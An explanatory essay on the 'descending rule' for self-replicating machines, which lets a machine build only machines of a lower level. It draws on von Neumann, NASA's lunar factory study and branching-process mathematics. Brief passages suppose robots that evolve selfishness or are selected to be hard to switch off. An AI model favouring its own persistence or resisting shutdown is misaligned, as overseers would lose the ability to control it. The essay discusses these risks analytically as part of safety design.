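# Machines that may build only lower-level machines: a limit on generations, not on numbers

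## The rule that machines may build only lower-level machines

The descending rule is a proposed safeguard against robots that self-replicate out of control. A machine self-replicates when it builds another machine with the same abilities, including the ability to build. Under the rule, designers assign each machine a level, and a machine may build only machines of a strictly lower level than its own. Every line of builders therefore ends with machines that may build nothing.

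NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study on space robotics, took its ground rule for self-replication from the mathematician John Kemeny, who wrote in 1955 that a living organism makes another like itself out of the inert matter around it. A self-replicating machine would do the same with ore, scrap or spare parts.

Copying becomes a problem when the copies also make copies. Suppose a machine builds one duplicate a month and every duplicate does the same. The number of machines doubles each month, reaching 1,024 after ten months, more than a million after twenty and more than a billion after thirty. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, point out that such calculations treat the machines as immortal. A real machine would probably wear out after some number of copies, or its owners would put it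 to other work once they had enough.

Even so, people have long feared that self-replicating machines might displace living things, a fear that Freitas and Merkle trace back to writers of the 1910s. They also quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson said such machines could end economic scarcity or, used unwisely, offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster". In the extreme case, called grey goo, tiny replicators consume everything within reach to make more of themselves. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines for the Moon, thinks the public greatly exaggerates the threat but that designers must address it anyway. Ellery also doubts that people will forgo such a useful technology. The NASA team envisioned a similar use, a 100-ton "seed" factory landed on the Moon that would use local materials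 to run and to build further factories.

The rule is attractive because it lets machines go on building useful things and forbids them only from building their equals.

### How the rule works

Designers give every machine a level, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If machine x builds machine y, the level of y must be lower than the level of x, or L(y) < L(x). A level-0 machine may not build any machines, because there is no lower level.

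For example, a factory at level 2 could build assembly robots at level 1, which build carts at level 0. The carts haul material and build nothing. The factory may also build carts directly, because the rule requires only a lower level, not the next one down. The factory may not build a second factory, and a robot may not build another robot. If the site needs more robots, the factory has to build them.

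The rule that machines may build only lower-level machines is stricter than a ban on self-copying. If machines were forbidden only to build their own kind, a factory could build robots and the robots could build a new factory, so the pair would multiply about as well as a single self-copying machine. The stricter rule prevents this because robots are at a lower level than the factory and so may not build one. The rule must also apply to every machine, including those built by other machines. If it applied to the factory but not to its robots, the robots could start copying themselves.

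This assumes that the levels reflect machines' actual abilities, so that a copy with the same abilities gets the same level as the original. Assigning those levels is itself a substantial problem.

### From supposed law of nature to design rule

Many people once thought something like the descending rule was a fact about machines. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) sets out the reasoning behind that belief, in lectures von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. (Arthur Burks edited the lectures heavily after von Neumann's death, working from a poor transcript of a recording.) A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes. An automaton that builds another also seems to need a complete description of its product and instructions for assembling it, so the builder would have to be more complicated. On this view construction is degenerative,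 meaning that machines can build only machines simpler than themselves.

But living things produce their equals, and over evolutionary time they have produced descendants far more complex than their ancestors. Von Neumann remarked that the two conclusions contradict each other, yet each seems obvious when one looks at the examples that favour it.

He reconciled them with a threshold. Below some minimum number of parts, construction is degenerative, but above it a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process can become "explosive". For machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions, though he admitted that he had no good estimate. He also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to measure "complication", by which he meant how involved a machine's operations are, not its structure, so the number of parts was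 only a very crude substitute.

The guess depends heavily on what counts as a part. The NASA team considered a robot that needs only to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot to "reproduce". The first robot could be very simple and still produce its equal, because the second was already almost complete. A designer therefore needs to know what parts will be available to a machine, and can't assume that it is below the threshold just because it is simple.

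What was wrong with the argument that a builder must be more complicated than its product? Von Neumann's answer was a design, which Freitas and Merkle set out in four pieces. A constructor, A, builds whatever a blueprint describes. A copier, B, duplicates blueprints. A controller, C, runs the other two in turn. The last piece is the blueprint itself; write f(X) for the blueprint of a machine X. Now give the machine the blueprint of its own working parts, f(A + B + C). The controller first has B duplicate the blueprint. It then has A follow the blueprint and build a new constructor, copier and controller, and it joins the duplicate blueprint to them. The result is

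(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C)

with nothing lost between parent and offspring. The machine uses the blueprint twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as a pattern to duplicate without interpreting it. So the blueprint never has to contain a blueprint of itself, and the regress that seemed to force the builder to be bigger never gets going.

A small change takes the offspring past the parent. Add to the blueprint some further device D that the parent does not have:

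(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + f(A + B + C + D)

The offspring now has D and can do something its parent could not. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of this period, stress that von Neumann wanted machines that would grow more capable over the generations until they could solve hard scientific and engineering problems. Self-reproduction was a means to that. The descending rule would forbid both constructions, because the offspring's level is not lower than its parent's in either one.

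Von Neumann's design was not an engineering plan, but it showed that such a machine was logically possible, which is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. He left out fuel, energy and repair, and worked out the details only for a grid of abstract cells, where one machine and its blueprint would fill roughly 200,000 cells. Taylor and Dorin date the first computer implementation, which was somewhat simplified, to 1995.

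The belief that machines can build only simpler machines outlived von Neumann. The NASA team that met in the summer of 1980 still found people claiming a "necessary degeneracy" in machine construction, and addressed the claim in the chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982). The usual example was that an automated assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. This shows that some machines fall below von Neumann's complexity threshold, which he never denied, but not that all machines do. After reviewing his work, the team found no fundamental inconsistency or insoluble paradox in the idea of a self-replicating machine. The team planned the opposite of degeneracy for its lunar factory, whose successors engineers on Earth could improve or enlarge by remote design.

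The descending rule imposes by design the degeneracy that many people had thought unavoidable. Because degeneracy is not a law of nature, a high-level builder may be able to build its equal, so someone must enforce the rule by either leaving that ability out or preventing the machine from using it.

### The rule as a safety proposal

No scholarly work appears to explicitly propose the rule that machines may build only lower-level machines. The plainest statement of it is *An Implication of the Zeroth Law of Robotics*, a personal journal entry by Morosoph on Slashdot, a technology news and discussion site. Morosoph starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to protect and obey people, and from his overriding "zeroth" law, which forbids robots to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. Morosoph expects people to build war robots that do not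 follow these laws, and argues that such robots should not be able to reproduce. If they must build other robots, those robots have to be less complex than their builder and be bound by the same condition. Morosoph says that any robot that can build robots and lacks this condition should be destroyed.

The entry covers only robots outside Asimov's laws; law-abiding robots may reproduce. Morosoph worries about evolution over many generations, not the number of robots. When robots build robots, copying errors occur, and an error that makes a robot favour its own survival or that of its offspring will tend to spread. Over many generations robots would become selfish, and their wired-in laws could also mutate. Preventing robots from reproducing would prevent this evolution. The argument about selection is sensible, but it is made in a few paragraphs without evidence, and it relies on the same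 "complexity" that von Neumann said nobody could measure.

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *keeping self replicating nanobots in check*, applies a similar scheme to building instructions. A nanobot (a microscopic robot) may not duplicate its own instructions and must get them from a "master" nanobot, which holds a master copy in a different format. The masters get theirs from a higher order of master, so each copy can produce copies only "on a lower level". A mutated copy can spread to lower levels but cannot sustain itself. One commenter objected that this just moves the problem up a level, to runaway masters. The poster replied that the masters would be fewer and bigger, and so perhaps easier to control or destroy, but later conceded that ordinary error-checking would probably be enough.

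Freitas and Merkle recommend part of this arrangement. They would keep replicators inside controlled factories and have them make simpler products that cannot replicate, such as medical devices. These products are level-0 machines. But the replicators may still copy themselves inside the factories, which the descending rule would not allow.

The nearest peer-reviewed proposal is Ellery's, which borrows from cell biology. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, lose 50 to 200 units of DNA each time a human cell divides. When they get too short, typically after about 50 divisions, the cell stops dividing. A self-replicating machine could carry a similar counter. This would work much like a level that falls by one with each copying, though the machines may otherwise be alike. Ellery warns that counters can fail as they do in cancer, where cells rebuild their telomeres and divide without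 limit.

### Length of lineage and size of population

Ellery describes the counter as a limit on the number of replication cycles, and also as a limit on the number of offspring any one machine can have. These limits differ because a cap on cycles restricts how many generations can separate the first machine from its most distant descendant, but not how many machines each one builds. Even a cell, which can only split once into two new cells, could by Ellery's figure leave around 10<sup>15</sup> descendants after the population doubles 50 times.

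The rule that machines may build only lower-level machines limits the number of generations but not the number of machines, because it does not require each machine to stop after building a certain number of others. The rule is appealing because self-copying machines multiply through successive generations, so cutting off the generations seems to stop the multiplying.

In the three-level example, the longest possible lineage is factory, robot, cart, which makes two generations after the first machine. The rule doesn't limit the size of the population, because the factory may keep making robots, and the robots carts, for as long as they run and have materials. It is therefore relevant to the fear of Morosoph's selfish robots, which need long lineages to evolve, but it doesn't rule out grey goo, which needs only a large number of machines.

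## Why the rule limits the number of generations

A machine can only build machines whose level is at least 1 lower than its own. If the first machine has level n, a machine k generations later therefore has a level of at most n − k. No machine has a level below 0, so there can be at most n generations after the first machine.

A lineage reaches this limit only if every builder builds a machine exactly one level below its own. If the level-2 factory builds a cart directly, that lineage ends after one generation instead of two. The proof assumes nothing about time or materials, so the limit is the same whether a factory runs for a week or a thousand years.

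*Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, a mathematical paper on how replicating machines multiply, includes a case in which no replica has more than m direct ancestors. This sets the same limit by counting generations up instead of down, because a machine in generation k has k ancestors. Designers could therefore have each machine carry a count of its ancestors instead of a level, and forbid it to build once the count reaches the maximum.

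The proof needs more care when machines build together. Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, points out that several robots might have to work at the same time to produce a new one. Suppose a level-5 machine and a level-4 machine jointly build a third. If the rule only requires the product to be lower than the highest builder, the product may be another level-4 machine. That machine can then join the level-5 machine to build another level-4 machine, and the rule allows this line of level-4 machines to continue for as long as the level-5 machine keeps working.

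Requiring the product to be lower than all of its builders restores the proof, because the level then falls along every line of descent. But designers would have to decide which kinds of help count as building. If a level-0 cart that brings parts to the site counts as a builder, the team is not allowed to build anything, because no level is lower than 0.

### Levels that are not whole numbers

The proof relies on the fact that any collection of whole numbers, counting from 0 up, has a smallest member. In an endless lineage, every level would have a lower one after it, so the levels would have no smallest member. Therefore, there can't be an endless lineage. Mathematicians call an order well-founded if nothing can descend in it forever. Programmers use the same idea to prove that a loop will eventually stop.

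If levels could be fractions, a lineage could go on forever. Suppose the first machine has level 1, its child 1/2, its grandchild 1/4, and so on. Every machine obeys the rule, because each level is lower than the one before. But the level after k generations is 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which is never 0, so there is always a lower level for the next machine. Negative levels would also allow an endless lineage, because there would be no lowest level.

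If levels can be fractions, requiring a smallest step restores the limit on generations. If the first machine has level n and each generation must lower the level by at least d, the level after k generations is at most n − kd, so there can be at most n/d generations. With a first machine of level 1 and a smallest step of 0.01, there can be at most 100 generations.

This matters for loosely worded versions of the rule, such as Morosoph's Slashdot proposal, which requires a robot to be "less complex" than its builder but doesn't specify by how much. If designers measured complexity by something that varies smoothly, such as precision, each machine could be very slightly simpler than the last. Counting parts would give whole numbers, but a machine with a million parts could still have nearly a million generations of descendants, each with one part fewer. Storing the level in a computer as a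 standard 64-bit fraction doesn't help much either, because a program that starts at 1 and keeps halving reaches zero only after 1,075 steps.

A finite limit can be too large to be useful. The simplest solution is to allow only a short list of levels. With ten levels, no lineage can have more than nine generations after the first machine, whatever numbers the designers assign to the levels.

Every lineage can also be certain to end even if there is no limit on how long a lineage can be. This happens if the levels are the whole numbers plus one level above them all, which mathematicians call ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals are numbers that continue past the whole numbers. A machine of level ω may build a machine of any whole-number level, since all of them are lower. If its first child has level 7, the lineage through that child can have at most eight generations after the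 first machine, since the child can be followed by seven more. If the child has level 7,000,000, the limit is 7,000,001.

Every lineage still ends, because each child of the first machine has a whole number as its level. But nobody can name a limit on the number of generations before the first child exists. Even then, the limit applies only to that child's descendants, because the first machine may later build another child with a higher level.

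Gitik gives a similar example from calculus. The "machines" are polynomials, and each one "builds" its derivative. For example, t³ builds 3t², which builds 6t, which builds 6, which builds 0. The degree of the polynomial (its highest power of t) acts much like a level, falling by one at each step until only a constant is left. Every line reaches zero, but there is no longest line, because a polynomial can have any degree. Gitik counts zero as a machine, and it is the only one in this system that copies itself. If the system also includes functions such as e<sup>t</sup>, which is its own derivative, some machines never descend.

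In practice, designers would create a level like ω if they let the first machine choose its children's levels with no maximum. They can avoid the problem by setting a maximum.

### What machines can build and what they may build

A theorem about machines' abilities also closely resembles the descending rule. In *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) set out to define precisely a threshold that von Neumann had only guessed at. Above this threshold, a machine's offspring need not be worse at reproducing than the machine itself.

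*On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008) defines a "machine" as anything that can produce offspring, whether a robot, a bacterium or a piece of software. It also defines a generation function, G. If machine x uses resource r to make y, then y = G(x, r). The product y may be another machine or something else, such as scrap.

The theory then sorts the machines in rounds. The first round keeps only those that can build some machine. Each later round keeps only those that can build a machine kept in the round before. A machine that drops out in the first round has generation rank 0, one that drops out in the second has rank 1, and so on. The rank of a machine that drops out is therefore the length of the longest lineage it could start with the resources available. Some machines may never drop out, and these have full rank.

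Kabamba and colleagues prove that generation "in most cases" strictly and irreversibly lowers the rank from parent to offspring. To see why, suppose x has rank 3, is not of full rank, and builds y. If y could start a lineage of three generations, x could start one of four by building y first. But then x would have survived another round, so its rank would not be 3. So y has rank 2 or lower. The same reasoning works for any machine that eventually drops out, and no later descendant can recover the lost rank.

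The exceptions are the machines that the sorting never removes. If there are finitely many kinds of machine, the sorting must eventually stop removing any. Each kind that remains can build another kind that remains, so rank need not fall from one generation to the next. The number of rounds until the removals stop is the von Neumann rank threshold, and a machine can avoid degeneracy if and only if its rank reaches that threshold. Kabamba and colleagues also derive the least information needed to specify such a machine and the shortest description of it in a given language.

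The theory makes von Neumann's idea exact, but one cannot determine a machine's rank from its size or number of parts. To calculate it, one must already know what every machine in the system can build.

Menezes and Kabamba apply the method to a robot made of LEGO parts that builds copies of itself with the help of assembly stations. They count any object made of two or more joined components as a machine, list nine of them, and tabulate which can build which. They then strike out the machines that can build nothing, and repeat the step with those that remain. The first pass removes five assemblies at various stages of completion, the second removes two assembly stations, and the third removes a robot fitted with a gripper. Only the original robot remains, which gives a threshold of 3.

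However, the paper's list of building steps includes a step in which the robot with the gripper builds the original robot, and the table omits it. If the step is restored, the robot with the gripper never drops out, and the threshold is 2. The omission made a machine that could have endless generations of descendants appear to be limited to two.

The theorem is about what machines can build, while the descending rule is about what they are allowed to build. A machine below the threshold can't build its equal, so no rule has to forbid it. A machine at the threshold can have descendants that are as good at reproducing as it is, so the rule is needed only for machines that have reached the threshold.

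If designers delete from the table every act of building that the rule forbids and sort the machines again, every machine drops out, and none has a rank higher than its level. In the earlier example, the cart has rank 0, the robot rank 1 and the factory rank 2. A machine's rank after this deletion is the lowest level that designers could give it without forbidding something they want it to build.

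A machine's level stays the same until someone changes it, but its rank depends on the resources available. New kinds of parts can give a machine new abilities and raise its rank. Designers who rely only on what a machine is unable to do would have to recalculate its rank whenever the supplies change.

The sorting is done one builder at a time, so it can miss a group of robots that can copy itself even though none of them can build anything alone. Gitik handles this by defining the generation function for sets of machines and calling a set self-replicating if it can produce itself.

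### Errors that grow from copy to copy

Kabamba and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated two-joint robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm picks up the components of another arm and counts as having reproduced if it puts them in place within an allowed tolerance. Because of the arm's geometry, errors could grow from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. Sensing and correcting the errors through feedback prevented this. The ranks the researchers calculated agreed with the simulation in both cases.

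An arm with a slightly misplaced part reaches slightly off target, so it may build the next arm less accurately than it was built. Suppose the parts of the first copy are 0.1 millimetres out of place, the error doubles each generation, and the tolerance is 1 millimetre. The errors in the next three copies are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 millimetres. The fifth copy is 1.6 millimetres out and fails. Starting with ten times the accuracy would add only three generations.

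All these arms have the same design, but each can have fewer generations of descendants than its parent. Their poor accuracy has the same effect as assigning each arm a lower level than its parent.

Designers shouldn't rely on copying errors to limit the number of generations, because the error correction that makes a machine reliable also removes that limit. *Machines making other machines* (2005), a report on self-replicating blocks at MIT, describes good error control as a key requirement. The MIT system detects and removes wrongly placed blocks, and correct structures can then duplicate exponentially. An assigned level limits the number of generations after a machine even when the machine is accurate.

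The simulation also covers only one simple arm placing existing components, and doesn't include making those components or finding the materials. It shows that errors can end a lineage, but not how many generations a real factory would last.

### How a generation limit restricts evolution

Robots could become selfish, as Morosoph feared, only if they passed on their copying errors and some errors led to more descendants than others. Lecture notes from Binghamton University illustrate this inheritance with von Neumann's design, in which a mutation in the blueprint changes the offspring. Under the descending rule, a level-0 machine cannot pass on a mutation because it builds nothing.

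Selection becomes powerful through repetition. Menezes and Kabamba, in *Selective Evolutionary Generation* (2011), model a contest between two types of machine that leave F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> descendants in each round. After N rounds, the odds of picking a descendant of the first type rather than the second are

(F<sub>1</sub>/F<sub>2</sub>)<sup>N</sup>

If the first type leaves 10% more descendants per round, the odds are 1.1 to 1 after one round, about 2.6 to 1 after ten, and about 117 to 1 after 50.

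The rule keeps N small. If the first machine has level n, only the machines in generations 1 to n − 1 can compete by building more machines than one another, so there are at most n − 1 rounds of competition. A level-2 factory allows one round, between the robots it builds. Robots that build 10% more carts gain only that 10%, because carts can't build anything.

Even this probably overstates how much selection could do. The model assumes that a trait gives the same advantage every time, but under the rule each generation is a different kind of machine. A trait that helps a factory build more robots may be useless in a robot. The assumption is more reasonable if the machines are alike except for a counter, as in Ellery's telomere scheme. A limit of 50 generations would then allow 49 rounds of selection, enough to turn a 10% advantage into odds of about 107 to 1. The limit therefore needs to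 be much lower than 50 to restrict selection much.

Copying errors also have fewer chances to build up. Suppose each act of building has a 1% chance of introducing a particular fault. A lineage then has about a 2% chance of acquiring it over two generations and about a 63% chance over 100.

But these are the chances for a single lineage, and the rule allows any number of lineages. If a factory builds a million robots in the first generation, a fault with a 1% chance per robot will appear in about 10,000 of them. How much protection does a generation limit give when one generation can be this large?

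How much a limit on generations helps depends on how many copying errors a dangerous trait requires. Suppose a trait needs five particular changes, each of which occurs in one copy in 1,000. The chance that all five occur in the same copy is one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Evolution normally needs far fewer copies because it can accumulate the changes one at a time. Once the first change has spread, the second only has to occur in one of the many machines that already have the first, and so on. Each step might take a few thousand copies, but the process needs at least five generations. With only two generations, the machines can't accumulate the changes this way and would need something like 10<sup>15</sup> copies to get all five by luck.

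Numbers like that are not absurd for very small machines. *Architectural Considerations*, a design study by J. Storrs Hall, calculates that a simple microscopic replicator could reach a population of 10<sup>18</sup> in 60 generations, or about 69 days. The descending rule would forbid the replicator from copying itself, but it would still allow a population that large.

For larger robots, the more realistic danger is a trait that needs only one or two errors. At the same error rate, a million robots would include about 1,000 with any given single error and about one with any given pair. A generation limit protects well against complicated traits that evolve step by step, but it does little to prevent these simple faults. If a single error lets a robot ignore its level, that robot can start a lineage with no limit, in which selection can continue indefinitely.

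Another way to prevent evolution is to make machines that don't survive mutation. Von Neumann's design could build a very wide range of things and tolerate some mutations, and both abilities help machines evolve. Freitas and Merkle argue that replicators meant to be safe should have simpler designs without these abilities. They also suggest describing a machine by a blueprint of its parts rather than a recipe of building steps. Errors in a recipe can have effects ranging from a small adjustment, if they come late, to a change in the whole machine, if they come early, and this range gives selection more variation to act on. They quote the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought that building a replicator that could evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal."

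If Drexler is right, a strict generation limit adds little for machines of this kind, because most errors would break them. But his argument is about mechanical parts. Robots also run on software, and changing one setting may alter what a robot does without breaking it.

*To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper on self-replicating machines for the Moon, proposes several layers of control to keep them from evolving. In one layer, a central facility mass-produces the machines so that they don't copy themselves. Every machine is then one generation away from the facility and has no descendants to inherit its errors.

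However, designs can evolve even when no lineage is longer than one generation. Inverse's *This robot arm can build its own robots* describes an experiment in which a "mother" arm assembled small robots from cubes with motors inside. The arm learned which arrangements of cubes moved best and used this to design the next batch. It did this hundreds of times, and each batch moved slightly better than the last. The small robots built nothing, so the arm could have been level 1 and the robots level 0. The article calls the batches generations, but by the definition used for the descending rule, all the robots belong to generation 1.

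The improvements built up in the arm's records, not in a line of robots, and a limit on generations doesn't affect those records. The robots became better at moving because the arm measured how well they moved. A builder that instead favoured the designs that stayed in operation longest could end up producing robots that are hard to switch off, which is close to the selfishness Morosoph feared. To prevent this, designers would also have to stop builders from changing their own designs, or have people check each change before the next batch.

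## Why the rule does not limit the number of machines

The proof that a level-n machine can have at most n generations after it depends only on the level of each new machine, not on how many machines its builder has already built. Suppose a level-1 factory builds one level-0 cart a day and never stops. Every cart is at a lower level than the factory, so the factory obeys the rule. The carts build nothing, so there is only one generation after the factory. But there are 1,000 carts after 1,000 days, and the total eventually exceeds any fixed number.

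There is no simpler counterexample, because a first machine at level 0 cannot build anything and the population stays at one. If the first machine is at any higher level, the rule does not limit the population.

A real factory would eventually wear out or run short of materials, but those limits come from its parts and surroundings and would apply even without the rule.

### Cars and assembly lines

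In the assembly-line example, the line would be at level 1 and the cars, which can't make another line, at level 0. No vehicle built another in 2025, yet manufacturers made 96.4 million of them, according to *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, a release from the International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers. At that rate, they would make a billion vehicles in a little over ten years.

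People run car assembly lines, supply the parts and decide how many vehicles to make, and they would stop if nobody bought the vehicles. So the car industry shows how many machines a single generation can contain, but it doesn't show that machines would reach such numbers without people.

According to *Theoretical Background*, the part of the NASA study that discusses the assembly line, a general-purpose building machine might make large numbers of "sterile" machines, which build nothing. If it instead made a duplicate of itself, with the instructions for making more duplicates, the process could become "explosive". Machines that copy themselves would tend to drive out those that don't.

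The descending rule forbids the duplicate and allows the sterile machines. For a large body of ore, the NASA team suggested a single factory with many labouring submachines, modelled on an ant or termite colony. The rule would permit such a colony to be any size.

However, NASA's contrast leaves out a builder that makes lesser builders, which are neither sterile nor copies of their maker. A factory that builds cart-building robots will produce carts much faster than a factory working alone.

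### Which levels can grow

The rule limits the number of machines only at the highest level. If the highest-level machines are at level 5, only a machine at level 6 or above could build another level-5 machine, and none exists. The number of level-5 machines therefore can't rise unless people make more.

The number of machines at every lower level can grow without limit, because the level-5 machine may build any number of machines at each level from 0 to 4. If each machine builds only machines one level below itself, the number of level-4 machines grows at a steady pace, since only the level-5 machine builds them. The number of level-3 machines grows faster and faster, because more and more level-4 machines are building them. Growth accelerates more at each level further down.

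*Extinction of decomposable branching processes* (2015) studies a similar kind of population, with individuals of types 1 to N, in which a parent of type i may have children only of type i or higher. If type 1 is the highest level of machine and type N the lowest, this is a looser version of the descending rule, since a parent may also have children of its own type. When such a population is balanced between growth and decline and dies out only after a long time, it almost always consists only of type N shortly before the end. Machines under the descending rule don't have to follow the same pattern of births and deaths, but their numbers also become concentrated at the bottom.

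### Why endless numbers need a builder that never stops

The cart factory has endlessly many children. If every builder eventually stopped, the number of machines could not grow forever under the rule. This follows from König's lemma, a theorem that the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König published in 1927. Applied to machines, it means that a family tree with infinitely many machines, each of which built only finitely many others, must contain an endless lineage, which the rule forbids.

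The proof starts with the first machine, which has infinitely many descendants but only finitely many children. At least one child must also have infinitely many descendants, because otherwise the first machine would have only finitely many. That child also has finitely many children, so by the same argument one of them has infinitely many descendants, and so on. These machines form a lineage that never ends.

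The same reasoning applies to people. If humanity never dies out, and everyone has finitely many children, then somebody alive today has a line of descendants that never dies out.

Under the descending rule, every lineage ends, so an infinite family tree must contain at least one machine with infinitely many children. That machine can never permanently stop building.

When the first machine has a whole-number level n, counting also shows that the total number of machines is finite if every builder stops. Generation 1 is finite because the first machine stops building. Generation 2 is finite because each of the finitely many machines in generation 1 builds only finitely many, and the same argument applies to each later generation up to generation n, where building ends. The lemma is more useful when the number of generations has no maximum, as with a first machine of level ω, because its proof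 doesn't rely on a maximum.

### Finite numbers with no maximum

Only a builder that never stops can produce infinitely many machines, and no real machine lasts forever, so the total will be finite. This may offer little reassurance, because a finite total can still have no maximum that anyone can state in advance.

The cart factory builds one cart a day, so the number it has built is finite on any date, but if the factory runs forever, that number eventually passes any limit. If the factory eventually breaks down, the total for all time is finite too. The rule doesn't set that total, because the same rule applies whether the factory lasts a week or a century.

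A puzzle from the University of Maryland, *The Emptier-Filler Game* (2022), makes this clearer. Filler puts a finite number of balls, each marked with a whole number, in a box. In each round Emptier takes out one ball, and Filler replaces it with any finite number of lower-numbered balls. For example, Filler may replace a ball numbered 1,000 with 999,999,999 balls numbered 999 and several hundred billion more numbered 8. Emptier wins if the box is ever empty.

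Emptier always wins, even though Filler seems to have an overwhelming advantage. *From a ball game to incompleteness*, an article on a ball game that players can continue for as long as they wish, likewise uses a result about trees to show that the game must end. Each ball can be treated as the parent of the balls that replace it. If the game went on forever, there would be infinitely many balls, each with finitely many children. By König's lemma, there would then be an endless line of balls with ever smaller numbers, which is impossible because whole numbers counted from 0 cannot decrease forever.

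Yet Filler can make the game last as long as he likes. Suppose the box contains one ball, numbered 1. Filler can replace it with a million balls numbered 0, or a billion, and Emptier then needs one more round to remove each of them.

In machine terms, each ball is a machine that builds one batch of lower-level machines and then retires. Any population of such machines dies out, but nobody can say beforehand how many machines there will be in total. In the puzzle's variant where the balls carry fractions or negative numbers, Filler can keep the game going forever, for the same reason that such levels would allow an endless lineage of machines.

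A maximum may also appear partway through. The Universe of Discourse (2026), a mathematics blog, describes a version of nim, a game in which players take turns removing beans from heaps. The heaps contain 1, 3, 4 and 8 beans, and there is a token marked ω, which a player may replace with a heap of any finite size. Before the first move, the game has no maximum length. If someone guesses 1,000 turns, the first player can replace the token with 10,000 beans, after which the game could last another 10,016 turns. But the ordinary heaps hold only 16 beans, so somebody must replace the token within 17 moves, and from then on the game has a maximum length.

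A factory that may build any finite number of carts is like the token. It has no maximum output until somebody decides how many carts it will build. The descending rule does not require anyone to decide this, so people planning for the machines' effects would have no upper limit on their number to work with.

### How fast the population can grow

Suppose the first machine has level n. Every builder starts work as soon as it exists and makes r machines per unit of time, each exactly one level below its builder. No machine wears out, and materials never run short.

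Let N<sub>j</sub>(t) be the number of machines in generation j at time t. There is one first machine, so N<sub>0</sub> = 1. It builds r machines per unit of time, so N<sub>1</sub>(t) = rt. At an earlier time s there were rs machines in generation 1, and together they were adding r × rs machines per unit of time to generation 2. Adding these up from time 0 to time t gives

N<sub>2</sub>(t) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> r · rs ds = (rt)²/2

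The same step gives (rt)³/6 for generation 3, and in general (rt)<sup>j</sup>/j! for generation j, where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. The formula divides by j! because each machine must be built after its parent. For example, a machine in generation 2 requires two building dates, one for its parent and one for itself, and only one of the two possible orders puts the parent first.

Generation n is at level 0 and builds nothing, so the sum stops there. The whole population is

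P(t) = 1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + (rt)³/3! + … + (rt)<sup>n</sup>/n!

If this series continued forever, it would equal e<sup>rt</sup>, which is exponential growth. The descending rule cuts the series off after n + 1 terms.

At the same building rate, no choice of levels gives a larger population than building every child one level down. Such a child may build everything that a lower-level child may build, so skipping levels only reduces the number of possible descendants.

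The table gives the results when each builder makes one machine a month.

| Level of the first machine | Machines after 12 months | Machines after 120 months | Share at level 0 after 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 121 | 99% |
| 2 | 85 | 7,321 | 98% |
| 5 | about 3,311 | 216,295,321 | 96% |
| 10 | about 56,500 | about 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 92% |
| 20 | about 160,900 | about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 83% |
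| No level limit | about 162,755 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>52</sup> | does not apply |

If the first machine is level 1, the population grows by one machine a month. If it is level 5, the population passes 200 million within ten years, and 96% of those machines cannot build anything. If it is level 20, the population after a year is only about 1% smaller than if every machine could copy itself.

The largest figures are physically unrealistic. If each machine weighed a kilogram, 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> of them would weigh about 3% as much as the Earth. The rule allows that many, but a shortage of materials would stop the growth long before then.

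### Why the figures exceed simple doubling

Simple monthly doubling gives 1,024 machines after ten months, but the formula without a level limit gives about 22,000. The totals differ because the two calculations make different assumptions about when new machines start building.

In the doubling calculation, every machine finishes one copy at the end of each month. The formula spreads the building evenly over the month, so a machine that appears in the first week does some building of its own before the month ends. The population then grows by a factor of about 2.72 a month instead of 2.

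This matters less under the descending rule, especially in the long run. If the first machine were level 5 and every machine built at the end of each month, there would be 1,586 machines after 12 months, about half the figure in the table, and about 199 million after 120 months, only 8% fewer. For machines that all copy themselves, the two methods differ by a factor of about 10<sup>16</sup> after 120 months.

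Building times may also vary at random. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of mathematical models that scientists in different fields have rediscovered, describes a model in which each species produces new ones at a constant average rate s. After time t, the original species has an average of st offspring, and an offspring that appeared at time t<sub>1</sub> has an average of s(t − t<sub>1</sub>) of its own. Adding up all the generations gives an average total of e<sup>st</sup>, which agrees with the formula when there is no level limit.

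*Fringe trees, Crump-Mode-Jagers branching processes and m-ary search trees* (2016) calls the same model a Yule process, in which the birth rate is proportional to the number of individuals. Under the descending rule, the rate is proportional only to the number of builders, because level-0 machines do not build. *Weak convergence of the number of vertices at intermediate levels* (2018) counts the members of such a population generation by generation, as the formula does.

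When building times are random, the formula gives only the average. A particular population can be far from it, so the average is not a safe estimate of the worst case. In the model without a level limit, once the average is large, there is about a 10% chance that the population is less than a tenth of the average and about a 5% chance that it is more than three times the average. Early luck has a lasting effect because, if the first machine happens to build its first few children quickly, all their descendants get a head start.

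### When the rule starts to slow growth

In the long run, the last term of the formula, (rt)<sup>n</sup>/n!, is much larger than the others, so the population grows polynomially, like t<sup>n</sup>. Doubling the time then multiplies the population by about 2<sup>n</sup>. With a first machine of level 5, the population rises from 216 million after 120 months to about 6.8 billion after 240 months, roughly 31 times as many.

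Polynomial growth is eventually much slower than exponential growth because the percentage increase keeps shrinking. With a first machine of level 5, the population is growing by about 37% a month after 12 months but by only 4% a month after 120. But the number of machines added each month keeps rising. After 120 months there are about 8.9 million builders, so the population is growing by about that many machines a month.

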